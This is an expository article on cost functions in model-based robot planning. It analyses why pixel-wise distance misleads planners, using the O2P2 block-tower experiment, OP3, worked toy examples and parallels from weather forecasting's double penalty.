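# Pixel-space and object-level cost functions in model-based planning: how the choice of objective makes a planner fail

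## How does a planner use a model and a cost to choose its actions?

Model-based planning controls a robot or simulated agent by trying out actions in a model before carrying any out. The model is usually a world model, a learned predictor that takes the current camera image and a proposed arm movement and outputs what the camera would show afterwards. A planning cost turns each predicted outcome into one number, with lower numbers for better outcomes. The planner searches over candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest cost. Researchers have used this method to push objects across tables, stack blocks and steer agents through mazes.

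In much of this work, a goal image specifies the task by showing how the scene should look at the end. The cost measures how far each predicted outcome is from that image. How it measures this distance matters a great deal, because only the cost guides the search towards the task.

### One planning step

*Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that pushes, grasps and folds things on a table. The arm first collects data by making random movements in front of a camera. A neural network learns from these recordings to predict future images, given the current image and a list of planned movements. The network receives no task or score during this period.

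Once the robot has a task, it works in a loop. The camera takes a picture, and the planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences, each several movements long. For every candidate, the network predicts the images the camera would record if the arm made those movements, and the cost function scores them. The arm carries out the first movement of the best sequence, and then the loop repeats with a new picture.

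Engineers call this loop model-predictive control, or MPC, and chemical plants and oil refineries used it long before neural networks could predict video. The planner plans several movements but executes only one. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the planner discarding the rest of each plan at the next time step and solving a new problem from the newly measured state. It replans because the model's predictions contain errors. Each prediction builds on the one before it, so the errors accumulate, and starting again from a new photograph removes the accumulated error. Replanning does not correct errors in the cost, because the same cost function scores the next batch of candidates.

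The number of steps a planner looks ahead is its horizon. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes the trade-off in choosing it. Suppose an agent must walk away from its goal to get through a doorway. A short horizon ends before the detour brings the agent closer to the goal, so the right first step looks like a bad one. A longer horizon can reveal the benefit, but the planner then has many more action sequences to search, and prediction errors have more steps to accumulate.

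Greedy planning has the shortest horizon and chooses each action only for its immediate effect on the cost. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports an experiment with greedy planning on real robot arms, using a horizon of one action. One goal image was not enough for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, so the researchers added two intermediate images, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The planner worked towards each image in turn.

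### The cross-entropy method

No planner can test every possible action. Even dropping one toy block onto a platform means choosing its shape, colour, orientation and position, and most of these vary continuously. A common solution is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which Reuven Rubinstein first developed to estimate the probabilities of rare events. CEM draws random candidates, keeps the best ones, and draws the next batch near them.

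The block-stacking planner of Janner, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning About Physical Interactions with Object-Oriented Prediction and Planning*, shows the method at work. The planner receives a picture of a block tower and has to rebuild it, one block at a time. For each block it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws 1,000 candidate actions uniformly from the whole range of possibilities. Each action names a block and a place to drop it.
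2. The model predicts where the blocks will come to rest after each drop, and the cost function scores the result.
3. The planner keeps the 100 candidates with the lowest cost, the best 10%, and fits a Gaussian distribution to them. This is a bell curve, with a mean and a spread for each quantity.
4. It draws the next 1,000 candidates from the fitted distribution, and it repeats the cycle until it has completed five rounds.

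If the good drops all lie near the left edge of the platform, the second batch clusters there, and by the fifth batch the candidates differ only slightly. The planner has then evaluated 5,000 drops to place one block. It executes its choice, observes the scene again and repeats the process until it has placed as many blocks as the goal image contains. A pyramid of six blocks takes 30,000 evaluations. The planning is greedy because the planner chooses each block for how well it fits the goal image now, without considering how the choice affects later blocks.

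Newer planners use the same method with different settings. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) uses a released configuration with 300 candidates, 30 rounds and 30 survivors per round, or 9,000 evaluations per plan. The time each prediction takes limits how many candidates a planner can practically evaluate. In the robot experiments of *V-JEPA 2*, a model that predicts compact features of the scene evaluated 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and took 16 seconds per action. A video-generation model on the same graphics card took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates.

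CEM uses the cost only to rank the candidates. If a designer doubles every cost, or adds a constant to all of them, the planner keeps the same 100 candidates and behaves as before. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, therefore define a cost as aligned with the task if, for any two candidate plans, it gives the lower number to the plan whose real outcome is better. They also point out that ranking gets harder as the search proceeds, so a cost may separate good plans from hopeless ones in the first round and still misrank the nearly identical candidates in the last round, from which the planner takes its action.

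### Scoring an outcome against a goal image

The simplest cost compares the predicted image with the goal image point by point. Write P for the predicted image and G for the goal image, each as a long list of colour values, three for every pixel (red, green and blue). The pixel cost is the sum of the squared differences, also known as the squared L2 distance:

C(P, G) = Σᵢ (Pᵢ − Gᵢ)²

Here i runs over every colour value at every pixel. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels with three colour values each, so the cost adds up 12,288 squared differences. It equals zero only if the two images are identical. Some researchers divide the sum by the number of terms to get the mean squared error, which ranks the candidates in the same order.

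The formula compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same location in the other image. If a red cube lands slightly to the left of its place, the formula therefore measures the differences in colour but not how far off the cube is. It also has no term for objects, so a cube affects the sum only through the pixels it covers.

Other costs start from a description of the scene. A segmentation mask is the set of pixels that belong to one object, so a scene with four blocks has four masks and a planner can compare blocks one at a time. A slot is a learned vector, or list of numbers, that is meant to describe one object. Janner and colleagues' system takes the masks as given and converts each one into a vector of this sort, with 256 numbers. A designer can use either masks or slots to build an object-level cost, which splits both scenes into objects, pairs the objects across scenes and adds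 up the differences within the pairs. More recently, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) applies an object-structured world model to robot-arm planning from goal images.

The third option, now very common, is a latent distance. A neural network called an encoder converts each image into a vector of features, and the cost is the distance between the two vectors. Mylonas and Spyropoulos use an encoder that divides an image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 1,280 numbers. Their basic cost is the average squared difference over all of these numbers. Their world model predicts the features directly, without generating an image. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) notes that some prominent systems add up squared differences and others absolute ones, but all of them give every direction in the feature space the same weight.

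### Why use a picture as the goal?

With a goal image, the designer doesn't have to write a reward function, a formula that scores any situation the robot may get into. Such a score is typically unavailable in the real-world settings that interest Ebert and colleagues. A new task requires only a new photograph, with no change to the world model and no separate reward predictor to train. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes a test in which robots must bring a room into a specified state, lists the goal image among the convenient ways of specifying that state, "simply by taking a picture".

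A picture also conveys things that are tedious to put into words. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) describes trials in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, controlled a robot and received one image of the finished layout, which showed each object's identity, relative position and spacing. The model succeeded in all three attempts at arranging a T shape and all three at arranging fruit, and the layouts seemed to match the intended ones more closely than in runs without the image.

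A photograph used as a goal does not separate the task from everything else in view. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal as a set of world states that are equivalent for the agent's purposes, so some variables may make no difference. A photograph shows only one state in the set. If the task is to put a fork to the right of a plate, a picture of the finished job also shows where the plate is on the table, where the robot's arm has come to rest and how the shadows fall, and nothing in the picture marks these details as incidental. *RT-Sketch* (2024), a study of robots that work from hand-drawn sketches, calls goal images over-specified and expects sketches to cope better with distracting objects. A goal image can also specify too little. *Rearrangement* observes that an object out of view could be anywhere the camera does not cover, and a picture is a poor way to ask for one thing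 to be inside another.

The cost function determines which differences between the prediction and the photograph count, and by how much, whether or not the designer thought about it. A pixel cost counts every difference in colour by its size alone, while an object-level cost counts differences between paired objects. Both are proxy objectives, measurable quantities that the planner optimises in place of what the designer wants.

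### Where a plan can go wrong

When a robot puts the wrong block in the wrong place, the mistake may lie in any of the components described above. The model may wrongly predict that a block will stay put when it will topple. The search may miss the best action, for instance because none of the 1,000 first-round candidates came near it and the later rounds settled on a different one. Or the cost may rank the outcomes wrongly, so that the planner finds the action with the lowest cost but the tower still doesn't match the picture. An observer who sees only the failed tower cannot tell which of these happened.

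Researchers can measure how much model error contributes to a planner's failures by replacing the model with an oracle simulator, the true simulator of the test environment, so that every prediction is exact. This removes only model error. The search still draws a limited number of candidate action sequences, and the cost still ranks them the same way.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to the model, the search and the cost separately. In one task, TwoRoom, a point-like agent must travel from one room to another through a doorway. On the most distant goals, a planner with a learned model and ordinary latent distance as its cost succeeded in 24% of cases. Replacing the model's predictions with exact ones from the simulator did not help, and the planner succeeded in 19% of cases. Searching four times as many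 candidates raised success on the most distant goals by at most 3.2 percentage points across the tasks studied. Keeping the learned model but replacing the cost with one that follows chains of neighbouring examples through the feature space raised success in TwoRoom to 94%.

A planner's failures can come from both its model and its cost. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the same planner succeeded 31% of the time on the most distant goals. Its success rate rose to 38% with an exact model alone, to 50% with a better cost alone, and to 74% with both. Larger model errors also do not always do more harm. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split prediction error into a part common to all candidate actions and a part that differs between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting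 the smaller part improved the choice of actions more.

Researchers have also tested pixel costs with a perfect model. *Know Thyself* (2021) describes a simulated robot that had to push one of three objects to the position shown in a goal image, using the simulator's own physics instead of a learned model. The planner succeeded in 16% of trials with a pixel cost and in 95% with a cost that excluded the robot's body from the comparison. In an earlier test by Janner and colleagues, a planner with a pixel cost and a perfect simulator still built some block towers incorrectly.

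## What happened when a planner with a perfect simulator built block towers?

Janner and colleagues presented their block-tower experiment at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019. They designed it to test a new model, Object-Oriented Prediction and Planning (O2P2), which learns to predict how blocks fall. For comparison, they gave another planner the true simulator and a pixel cost. That planner could predict every drop exactly, but it built slightly fewer towers correctly than the planner that used O2P2's imperfect predictions.

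### The task and the test

The planner had to rebuild each pictured tower in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each drop, it chose the block's shape (cube, rectangular cuboid or triangle), position, orientation and colour.

The picture did not show the order in which to place the blocks. The planner had to work out the order from physics, because a triangle meant for the top falls to the platform if nothing is there to hold it. The planner also had no action for picking up a block that had landed, so it could not undo a mistake.

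O2P2 was trained without demonstrations of tower building. The researchers simulated dropping a block onto a platform with up to four other blocks on it, and kept only the images from before and after the fall. They collected 60,000 training images this way, with random block positions, colours and orientations.

The researchers judged whether a finished tower was correct using the true state of the blocks in the simulator. They matched the built blocks to the goal blocks greedily, one pair at a time, and measured each pair's error in position, identity and colour. A tower passed only if every pair's error was below a threshold and every shape was right. One O2P2 tower failed because it had a green cuboid where the goal had a green cube. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary but report that changing it did not affect the ranking of the planners.

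Janner and colleagues do not state how many towers they tested, but a 2019 follow-up workshop paper by Veerapaneni, Co-Reyes and colleagues, *Object Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports using the same 110 goal images. These show structures such as bridges and pyramids, with up to nine blocks, while the training scenes had at most five.

### How O2P2 predicts and plans

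O2P2 consists of three neural networks, which the researchers trained together. A perception network converts each block's segment of the image into a vector. A physics network then predicts the vectors after all the blocks have come to rest. If oₖ is the vector of block k before the fall, the prediction is

ōₖ = oₖ + f(oₖ) + Σⱼ g(oₖ, oⱼ)

where f is a learned change that depends on the block alone, g is a learned effect of one block on another, and the sum runs over all the other blocks. The same f and g apply to every block, so the network can handle more blocks than it saw in training. It makes one prediction, of the final resting state, and skips the frames in between.

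The third network turns the vectors back into a picture. It draws each block separately, estimates how visible the block is at each pixel, and blends the drawings.

During training, O2P2's networks learned to reduce the squared pixel difference between their pictures and the real ones, along with a difference in the features of a pretrained image-recognition network. The planner instead measured the distance from the newly dropped block's predicted vector to that of the nearest goal block it had not yet matched. Scoring plans is harder than scoring predictions in training, because the planner must rank half-built towers against a finished one, whereas in training the correct picture shows exactly what the network should have predicted.

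The researchers could give the planner a new task by changing the cost, without retraining O2P2. When they scored each drop by the highest block pixel in the predicted picture, the planner built tall towers instead of copying one.

### The results

Four other planners attempted the same towers. One used O2P2 without its physics network, so it treated each block as if it would stay where it was dropped. Another used SAVP, the video-prediction model from *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (2018), which predicts whole images without dividing them into objects. SAVP combines a variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images from a compressed code, with an adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The last two planners were oracles, which tried out each candidate drop in MuJoCo itself.

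| Planner | Prediction | Cost | Correct towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No physics | Blocks stay where released | Distance between object vectors | 0% |
| SAVP | Learned, whole image | Pixel cost | 24% |
| O2P2 | Learned, object by object | Distance between object vectors | 76% |
| Oracle (pixels) | True simulator | Pixel cost | 71% |
| Oracle (objects) | True simulator | Comparison using object masks | 92% |

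If all five planners attempted the 110 towers, the pixel oracle built 78 correctly and failed on 32.

Janner and colleagues describe a common failure in which the planner began by dropping a single large block (a blue rectangular cuboid in their illustrated example) over the area that several smaller blocks occupied in the goal image. The simulator had correctly predicted where the block would land. The planner chose this move because one large block can bring more pixels close to the goal image than a small block in exactly the right place. The large block then stayed where it was, and the planner had to add the remaining blocks on top of it or around it.

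The researchers do not report how many of the failed towers began with a covering block, so the experiment shows that this failure occurs but not how much of the 29% it explains.

### What each comparison isolates

SAVP and the pixel oracle used the same cost function and search. Replacing SAVP's predictions with exact ones raised success from 24% to 71%, so most of the SAVP planner's failures came from its model. SAVP predicted its training scenes accurately, but its predictions got worse on the towers, which contained more blocks.

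The two oracles used the same perfect simulator, so neither made prediction errors. The one with object masks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the one with the pixel cost. This gap is the experiment's clearest evidence that the pixel cost itself caused failures, because better prediction cannot explain it.

However, the researchers gave the object oracle masks showing which pixels belonged to which block, and they did not give these to the pixel oracle. They provide no formula for the object oracle's cost, but they explain that each proposed action had to account for only one object in the picture, and that this restriction resolves some of the difficulties of comparing pixels. The 21-point gain therefore measures the combined effect of the masks and a cost that uses them. Any object-level cost needs some way to find the objects, which the masks provided here.

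Removing the physics predictions from O2P2 cut its success rate from 76% to 0%, even though the cost function stayed the same. Because the planner could no longer predict that blocks would fall, it gave its best scores to the positions where blocks appear in the goal picture, including positions high above an empty platform. It could therefore choose to place the top block first.

In the most striking comparison, O2P2 scored 76% and the pixel oracle 71%, but the two planners differ in both model and cost. Janner and colleagues attribute O2P2's lead to its better objective. There is good reason to agree, because a learned model can hardly predict MuJoCo better than MuJoCo does. Any real advantage must therefore come from the cost or from the masks that O2P2 received.

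But the lead is only about six towers out of 110. If the two planners were equally good and their results independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The gap between the two oracles is about 23 towers, and chance would produce one that large less than once in a thousand experiments. Because all the planners attempted the same towers, a tower-by-tower comparison would be more precise, but the researchers published only the totals. The gap between the oracles is much better evidence against the pixel cost than O2P2's win is.

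The experiment also lacks a planner that combines O2P2's predictions with a pixel cost. Such a planner was possible, because O2P2 can render its predictions as images. Without it, we can't tell how much of O2P2's 52-point lead over SAVP came from predicting blocks separately and how much from scoring them separately. The gap between O2P2 and the object oracle also mixes the effects of prediction and scoring, since O2P2 compared learned vectors and the oracle used masks.

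Even the object oracle failed on about nine towers. Its predictions were exact, so the failures must have had other causes, perhaps the limited search, choosing one block at a time, or a cost function that was still imperfect. The researchers do not analyse these failures.

### Segmentation and the real robot

In simulation, the simulator gave O2P2 the exact visible outline of each block in every picture (ground-truth segmentation). The SAVP planner and the pixel oracle did not have these outlines.

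Real camera images don't come with object outlines, so the researchers had to estimate them when they moved O2P2 to a Sawyer robot arm with coloured wooden cubes and cuboids. They located each block in the image by its colour and filled it with its average colour to remove shading. They then replaced its rough outline with the most similar one from the simulated training images. This procedure depends on plain blocks in distinct colours.

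Testing candidate drops was also difficult because O2P2 needed an image of each block held in position to predict its fall. Photographing thousands of candidates this way would have taken far too long. The researchers instead recorded the gripper holding each block at 100 positions and trained a small network to produce the block's vector directly from the proposed action.

They also added two pixel distances to the cost, which still included the distance between object vectors. Both pixel distances were computed within the segments of individual objects. One compared the camera image of the block with O2P2's rendering of it. The other compared O2P2's renderings of the block before and after its predicted fall, which penalised any movement. Real blocks behave less predictably than simulated ones, and this penalty made the planner favour positions where a block would already be stable when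 the gripper released it.

The robot arm built 17 of 25 towers correctly, or 68%. The researchers tested no other cost function on the robot, so the trial shows that the method can work with real images, but it doesn't show how a cost function over whole images would have performed.

### OP3 works without the masks

The workshop paper that gives the number of towers introduced a successor called OP3, short for object-centric perception, prediction and planning. Veerapaneni, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2020) later published a fuller account, *Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. OP3 learns to divide raw images into objects without being given a segmentation. It starts with a rough guess for a fixed number of slots. It then draws the scene the slots describe, compares the drawing with the real image and adjusts the slots, repeating these steps several times.

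OP3 learned from the same falling blocks as O2P2 and built 82% of the same towers correctly. Its lead over O2P2's 76% is again only about six towers, so it is safer to conclude that OP3 did about as well without the masks than that it did better. Five of O2P2's six authors also worked on OP3, so the two projects are not independent. OP3's comparison included neither oracle, so it does not check the pixel oracle's 71%.

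OP3's planning cost compares pixels. Each slot k produces a small picture gₖ of its object and a mask mₖ that marks where the object is visible. For the tower task, Veerapaneni and colleagues define the distance between a goal object a and a predicted object b as

D(a, b) = ‖mₐgₐ − m_b g_b‖₂

which is the L2 distance between the two masked pictures. The planner finds the pair with the smallest distance, scores the action by it, and removes that goal object from later comparisons once it has placed the block. The object oracle and the real robot also compared pixels or masks within single objects, and both built most of their towers correctly. The covering failure therefore cannot come from pixel comparison alone. The pixel oracle compared the whole picture at once, so one block could earn credit for the area of several.

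The team used a different distance for a harder task, in which the planner had to move blocks already in the scene, sometimes clearing one out of the way first. They were concerned that the L2 distance might depend more on a block's shape than its colour, and so reward the planner for putting a block of the wrong colour in the right place. The new distance counts the pixels where both masks are present and the colours nearly match, divides by the number of pixels where either mask is present, and subtracts the result from one. With it, OP3 succeeded on 73%, 55% and 41% of goals with one, two and three blocks. SAVP succeeded on 54%, 28% and 28%.

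Two further tests show how much OP3 depended on treating objects separately. A basic version with seven slots built 70% of the original towers, while a version with one slot for the entire scene built 7.3%. If the one-slot version used the same cost formula, it compared whole images, but its predictions also lost their object structure, so the drop cannot be attributed to the cost alone. Another version kept the separate slots but predicted their motion with an ordinary network that processed them all together. It built 2.7%, so scoring objects one by one again did not make up for poor predictions.

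### From dropped blocks to robot movements

Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) point out in *Slot-MPC* that O2P2 and OP3, early examples of this method, both relied on predefined high-level actions, such as dropping a block at a chosen spot. Their system instead plans the low-level movements of a simulated robot arm and compares the predicted slots with those of a goal image. On a block-stacking task, it succeeded in 42% of 50 trials, against 20% for a version without object-based representations.

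Planning accounts for only a small part of that 42%. The system starts its search from actions proposed by a second network trained to imitate expert demonstrations. That network alone stacked the blocks in 36% of trials, and the planner never succeeded without it.

Spieler and colleagues also changed only the cost, as the 2018 comparison of the two oracles had. When the planner compared the slots' masks instead of their vectors, stacking success fell from 42% to 30%. They explain that a squared difference between masks favours getting the background and larger objects right at the expense of small ones.

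## Why does pixel-wise distance prefer one large block to several small ones?

An example with tiny images reproduces the covering failure from the tower experiment without any physics or prediction error.

### Two squares and a gap

In a greyscale example, the background has the value 0 and every block has the value 1. The goal image shows two 4×4-pixel squares side by side, with two empty columns between them. Each square covers 16 pixels and the gap covers 8. Every wrong pixel adds (1 − 0)² = 1, so the pixel cost is the number of pixels that differ from the goal.

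| Scene | What differs from the goal | Pixel cost |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Both squares are missing | 32 |
| One square in its correct place | The other square is missing | 16 |
| One block, 10 wide and 4 high, over both squares | The gap is filled | 8 |
| Both squares in their correct places | Nothing | 0 |

In the empty scene, placing the correct square lowers the cost by 16 and placing the large block lowers it by 24, so a greedy planner chooses the large block. In images like these, the first block lowers the cost by the number of goal pixels it covers minus the number of background pixels it covers.

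The large block doesn't have to fit exactly. A block nine columns wide that starts at the left edge of the first square fills the gap and misses one column of the second square, for a cost of 12. An eight-column block in the same place costs 16, the same as the correct square. A covering block of the same height therefore has to be 9 to 11 columns wide to have a lower cost than the correct square. The planners in the tower experiment chose among three shapes and could not set a block's size, so they could cover only groups of blocks that one of those shapes roughly fitted. This may partly explain why the planner with the pixel cost and perfect simulator built most of its towers correctly.

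### When the covering block wins

Suppose the goal contains n blocks of the same colour, each with area a, and a single block could cover them all along with gaps of total area g. Placing one small block correctly leaves the other n − 1 missing, at a cost of (n − 1)a. The covering block leaves only the gaps wrong, at a cost of g. It wins the first move whenever

g < (n − 1)a

The correct square would lose to the covering block unless the gap between the two squares were at least four columns wide. A row of n blocks with equal gaps has n − 1 gaps, so the covering block wins whenever each gap is narrower than a block, however many blocks there are. Adding blocks widens the margin. The covering block wins by 8 with two squares and would win by 32 with five squares at the same spacing.

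Blocks in a tower usually touch, so g is zero. If two of the squares touch and have the same colour, one block eight columns wide produces exactly the same image as the pair, and both scenes have a cost of 0. Looking further ahead does not help a planner choose between them, and no cost computed only from the two images could separate them. A rule requiring exactly two blocks might break the tie, since adding a second block to the wide one would change the image unless the extra block was hidden, but this relies on information that is not in the image. In a real photograph, an edge or a shadow would often show where one block ends and the next begins.

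### Greedy choices that the planner cannot undo

When there is a gap between the squares, a planner that chose both moves together would avoid the mistake, because two correct squares have a pixel cost of 0, while any plan that includes the covering block has a pixel cost of at least 8. In this case, the failure occurs only when the planner is greedy and uses the pixel cost.

Joint planning makes the search harder. Two squares each one column out of place cost 16 together, and two squares each two columns out cost up to 32, the same as an empty scene. A covering block costs 16 when it is one column out and 24 when it is two columns out. If the planner can leave its second move unused, the covering block does at least as well as the pair until the search has placed the squares to within a column. The cross-entropy method narrows its search in each round, so it could settle on the covering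 block before trying a well-placed pair.

Once the large block has landed, adding more blocks cannot empty the gap, so the cost cannot fall below 8. If the planner has to place as many blocks as the goal contains, as in the tower experiment, it must then add a second one. A second square on top of the large block or beside it covers 16 pixels of background and raises the cost to 24.

A greedy planner would leave the large block in place even if it could remove it, because doing so raises the cost from 8 to 32. To recover, the planner would have to look three moves ahead, through one removal and two placements, with costs of 32, 16 and 0. The inability to remove blocks matters most for planners that look ahead, because it rules out this sequence.

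This explanation of the tower failures is an inference from the planning procedure that Janner and colleagues published. They describe the procedure for their own model and don't give a separate one for the pixel-cost planner. They also don't report the costs of the competing drops or discuss greedy choice as a cause. The inference is still fairly safe, because Veerapaneni and colleagues describe planning on the same task as "single-step greedy planning", but only a record of those costs could confirm it for a particular tower.

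### Colours and averages

Blocks of different colours make covering less attractive, but they do not rule it out. Keep the two squares and the gap, and give one square the value 0.6 and the other 1.0. Placing only the brighter square leaves the dimmer one missing, at a cost of 16 × 0.6² = 5.76. A covering block with the value v costs

16(v − 0.6)² + 16(v − 1)² + 8v²

This is lowest at v = 0.64, where it equals 5.38. The large block again has the lower cost, though only slightly, with a shade that appears nowhere in the goal image. The planner in the tower experiment could choose such in-between shades because its colour range was continuous. Even a covering block in the dimmer square's exact shade would have the lower cost here, at 5.44. If the squares touched, the best covering block would have the value 0.8 and a cost of only 1.28.

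The value 0.64 is the average of the 40 goal pixels under the block, because the mean of a set of numbers is the single value with the smallest total squared difference from them. Squaring favours the compromise because it makes one large error count more than several small ones with the same total. If the cost added up absolute differences instead, the best covering block would have the value 0.6 and a cost of 11.2, while placing only the brighter square would give a cost of 9.6, so the correct square would have the lower cost. In the first example, every difference was 0 or 1, so the two formulas give the same numbers and the covering block has the lower cost under both.

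In full colour, the background can determine whether the planner prefers one large block. Suppose the goal is a pure red square and a pure blue square. On a black background, placing one square correctly leaves a cost of 16, while the best block covering both, a dark purple, costs 19.2, so the planner makes the right first move. On a white background, a missing red or blue square is wrong in two of the three colour channels, so placing one square correctly leaves a cost of 32. The best covering block, a lighter purple, costs 25.6, so the planner chooses it instead.

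This pull towards averages is well known in image prediction. When several futures are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which often looks like none of them. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026), a study of world models for robots, describes the resulting blur as a long-standing problem of predictors trained on pixels.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short derivation for a single weather variable. They scale the variable so that its true variance is 1. A forecast whose standard deviation is σ and whose correlation with the truth is ρ then has an expected squared error of

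σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The error is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather has an error of 1, the same as a flat forecast of the average. Halving the forecast's variation reduces the error to 0.75. A network trained on squared error can therefore improve its score by forecasting weaker storms. When the researchers retrained an existing model, GraphCast, with a cost function that scores the strength of weather patterns separately from their alignment with the real weather, the finest detail it could represent realistically went from 1,250 km to 160 km. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, compared ten AI weather models and found a loss of fine detail in every design trained on squared error.

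In these studies, the network learns to predict an average over possible futures. In the block planner, the average is over neighbouring pixels, and it appears in the scene as a real block that the planner chose to place, not as a prediction error by the simulator.

### Small and faint objects count for little

An object missing from the scene adds its area multiplied by the square of its contrast to the pixel-wise distance, where contrast is the difference in value between the object and what is behind it. A 4 × 4 square with a contrast of 1 and a 10 × 10 block with a contrast of 0.4 each add 16. Leaving out a 2 × 2 block with a contrast of 1 adds 4, the same as placing a 10 × 10 block perfectly but getting its shade wrong by 0.2. A person asked to copy the scene would probably consider the missing block a much worse mistake.

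Pixel-wise distance does not weight objects by their importance to the task, and an important object can be tiny, such as a peg, a switch or the ball in a video game.

The same weighting also causes errors when networks learn to reconstruct images. *Dreaming* (2020) describes "object vanishing" in agents that learn world models from pixels, where the network misplaces small or thin objects or leaves them out. The paper attributes this to a weak training signal, because errors on small objects are insignificant beside errors on the other objects and textures that fill most of the image.

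*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) measured how such an omission affects behaviour. The researchers had a trained game-playing agent play from reconstructed frames instead of the real ones. An ordinary variational autoencoder preserved most of the picture but largely left out the game's very small ball, which the agent needed in order to play. The agent scored much lower with these reconstructions than with those from the researchers' own model, which was trained with a cost that gave more weight to the pixels that most affected the agent's decisions.

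A network may drop a small object because it has limited capacity and other errors add more to its loss. A planner with an exact simulator has no such limit, and it will place a small block correctly if no other move lowers the cost more. It goes wrong when it has to choose between blocks, as a greedy planner does at every move.

### No signal without overlap

A pixel cost is also a poor guide to how far an object is from its goal. Consider one row of the image, containing a strip w pixels wide with the value 1. Shift the strip sideways by d pixels. At one end, d pixels of the goal are now uncovered, and at the other end the strip covers d pixels of background. The cost is 2d until the strip has moved by its own width. After that the two positions no longer overlap, and every further shift costs the same 2w. The general formula is

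cost = 2 · min(d, w)

When a strip four pixels wide is shifted by 1, 2, 3 or 4 pixels, the pixel-wise distance is 2, 4, 6 or 8, respectively. It stays at 8 for larger shifts, whether 5 pixels or 50.

Researchers in differentiable rendering encountered this problem independently. Their programs adjust the objects in a synthetic picture to match a target picture by following the gradient, the rate at which the cost changes as an object moves slightly. *Plateau-reduced Differentiable Path Tracing* (Fischer and Ritschel, 2022) gives the example of a circle that has to move to a target position. The program succeeds only if the circle overlaps the target at the start, because otherwise the gradient is zero and the circle doesn't move. *Stylized Neural Painting* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2020) plots the same flat stretch in the cost for a square brush stroke. For comparison, it also plots a transport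 cost, which measures the effort of moving the paint from one place to the other and keeps rising with distance.

Flat stretches can also occur when objects hide one another. Fischer and Ritschel's program had to turn a coffee cup until its handle pointed to the right. While the handle was hidden behind the cup, small turns changed nothing in the picture, and a program using an ordinary renderer made no progress. The researchers checked their results against both the image and the scene's true settings, because on a flat stretch the image error stays the same whether or not the object is getting closer to its target.

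A planner that uses the cross-entropy method does not need gradients because it only ranks candidates. It can start from any drop that happens to overlap a goal block, and with 1,000 random drops onto a small platform, some probably will. *Generative Learning of Differentiable Object Models for Compositional Interpretation of Complex Scenes* (2025) notes that renderers often get past the problem in a similar way, by starting with many shapes so that some are likely to overlap the target. Fewer random candidates overlap anything when objects are small, the scene is large or the planner must get several things right at once. Otherwise identical blocks that overlap nothing get the same score, so the planner cannot favor the ones that came closer.

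An experiment with simulated objects suggests how serious this can become. In *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning*, Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to recreate pictures of up to five simple objects on a platform in MuJoCo, the simulator also used in the tower experiment. At each of 20 steps, the agent could add an object of any available type, size, colour and position, change the last one it had added, or do nothing. It received a reward only for the finished scene, so the experiment did not score each object greedily.

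The agent failed to learn the task when its reward was the pixel distance to the target picture, but it produced nearly perfect copies when the reward came from a discriminator. The discriminator is a second network, trained alongside the agent to tell its pictures from the targets. The agent trained with the discriminator even reached a much lower pixel distance than the one trained to minimise it. A random search scored by pixel error, run on 100 of the pictures, also failed after thousands of evaluations per picture.

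In a toy version with a single circle, Ganin and colleagues show that the pixel distance is flat wherever the circle does not overlap its target, while the discriminator's score still improves as the circle moves closer. They also note that many images lie at the same pixel distance from the target, although some are closer to it in meaning. Their agent was a learned policy, not a planner, so its failure rate does not carry over to planning. But their work does show that pixel distance can be a bad guide even when the only aim is to reduce it.

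### Why hiding an object beats misplacing it

If the strip is missing, the cost is w, one unit for each uncovered pixel. If it is present but shifted by d, the cost is 2 · min(d, w). Leaving it out therefore has a lower cost when d exceeds w/2. For example, a 4 × 4 square placed three columns from its correct position has a cost of 24, compared with 16 for no square.

Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. Haiden and Lledó (2023), in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, explain it for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. If a forecast puts heavy rain in the wrong place, a point-by-point score penalises it once for missing the rain where it fell and again for predicting rain where none fell. The error is twice that of a forecast with no rain. Most users would find the forecast with misplaced rain more informative, especially if the location was only slightly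 off. Haiden and Lledó use absolute error, so the effect comes from comparing point by point and would remain if absolute differences replaced squared ones.

Skok and Pic (2026), in *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields*, measured the trade-off by comparing forecasts of a bell-shaped event, with a standard deviation of 10 grid points, against the observed event. A forecast in the right place had a mean squared error of 0.19, and a forecast with no event had an error of 65. Shifting the event by 25 grid points gave an error of 110, and shifting it by 50 gave 135, about twice the error of leaving it out. Leaving the event out gave the lower error once the shift exceeded about 15 grid points.

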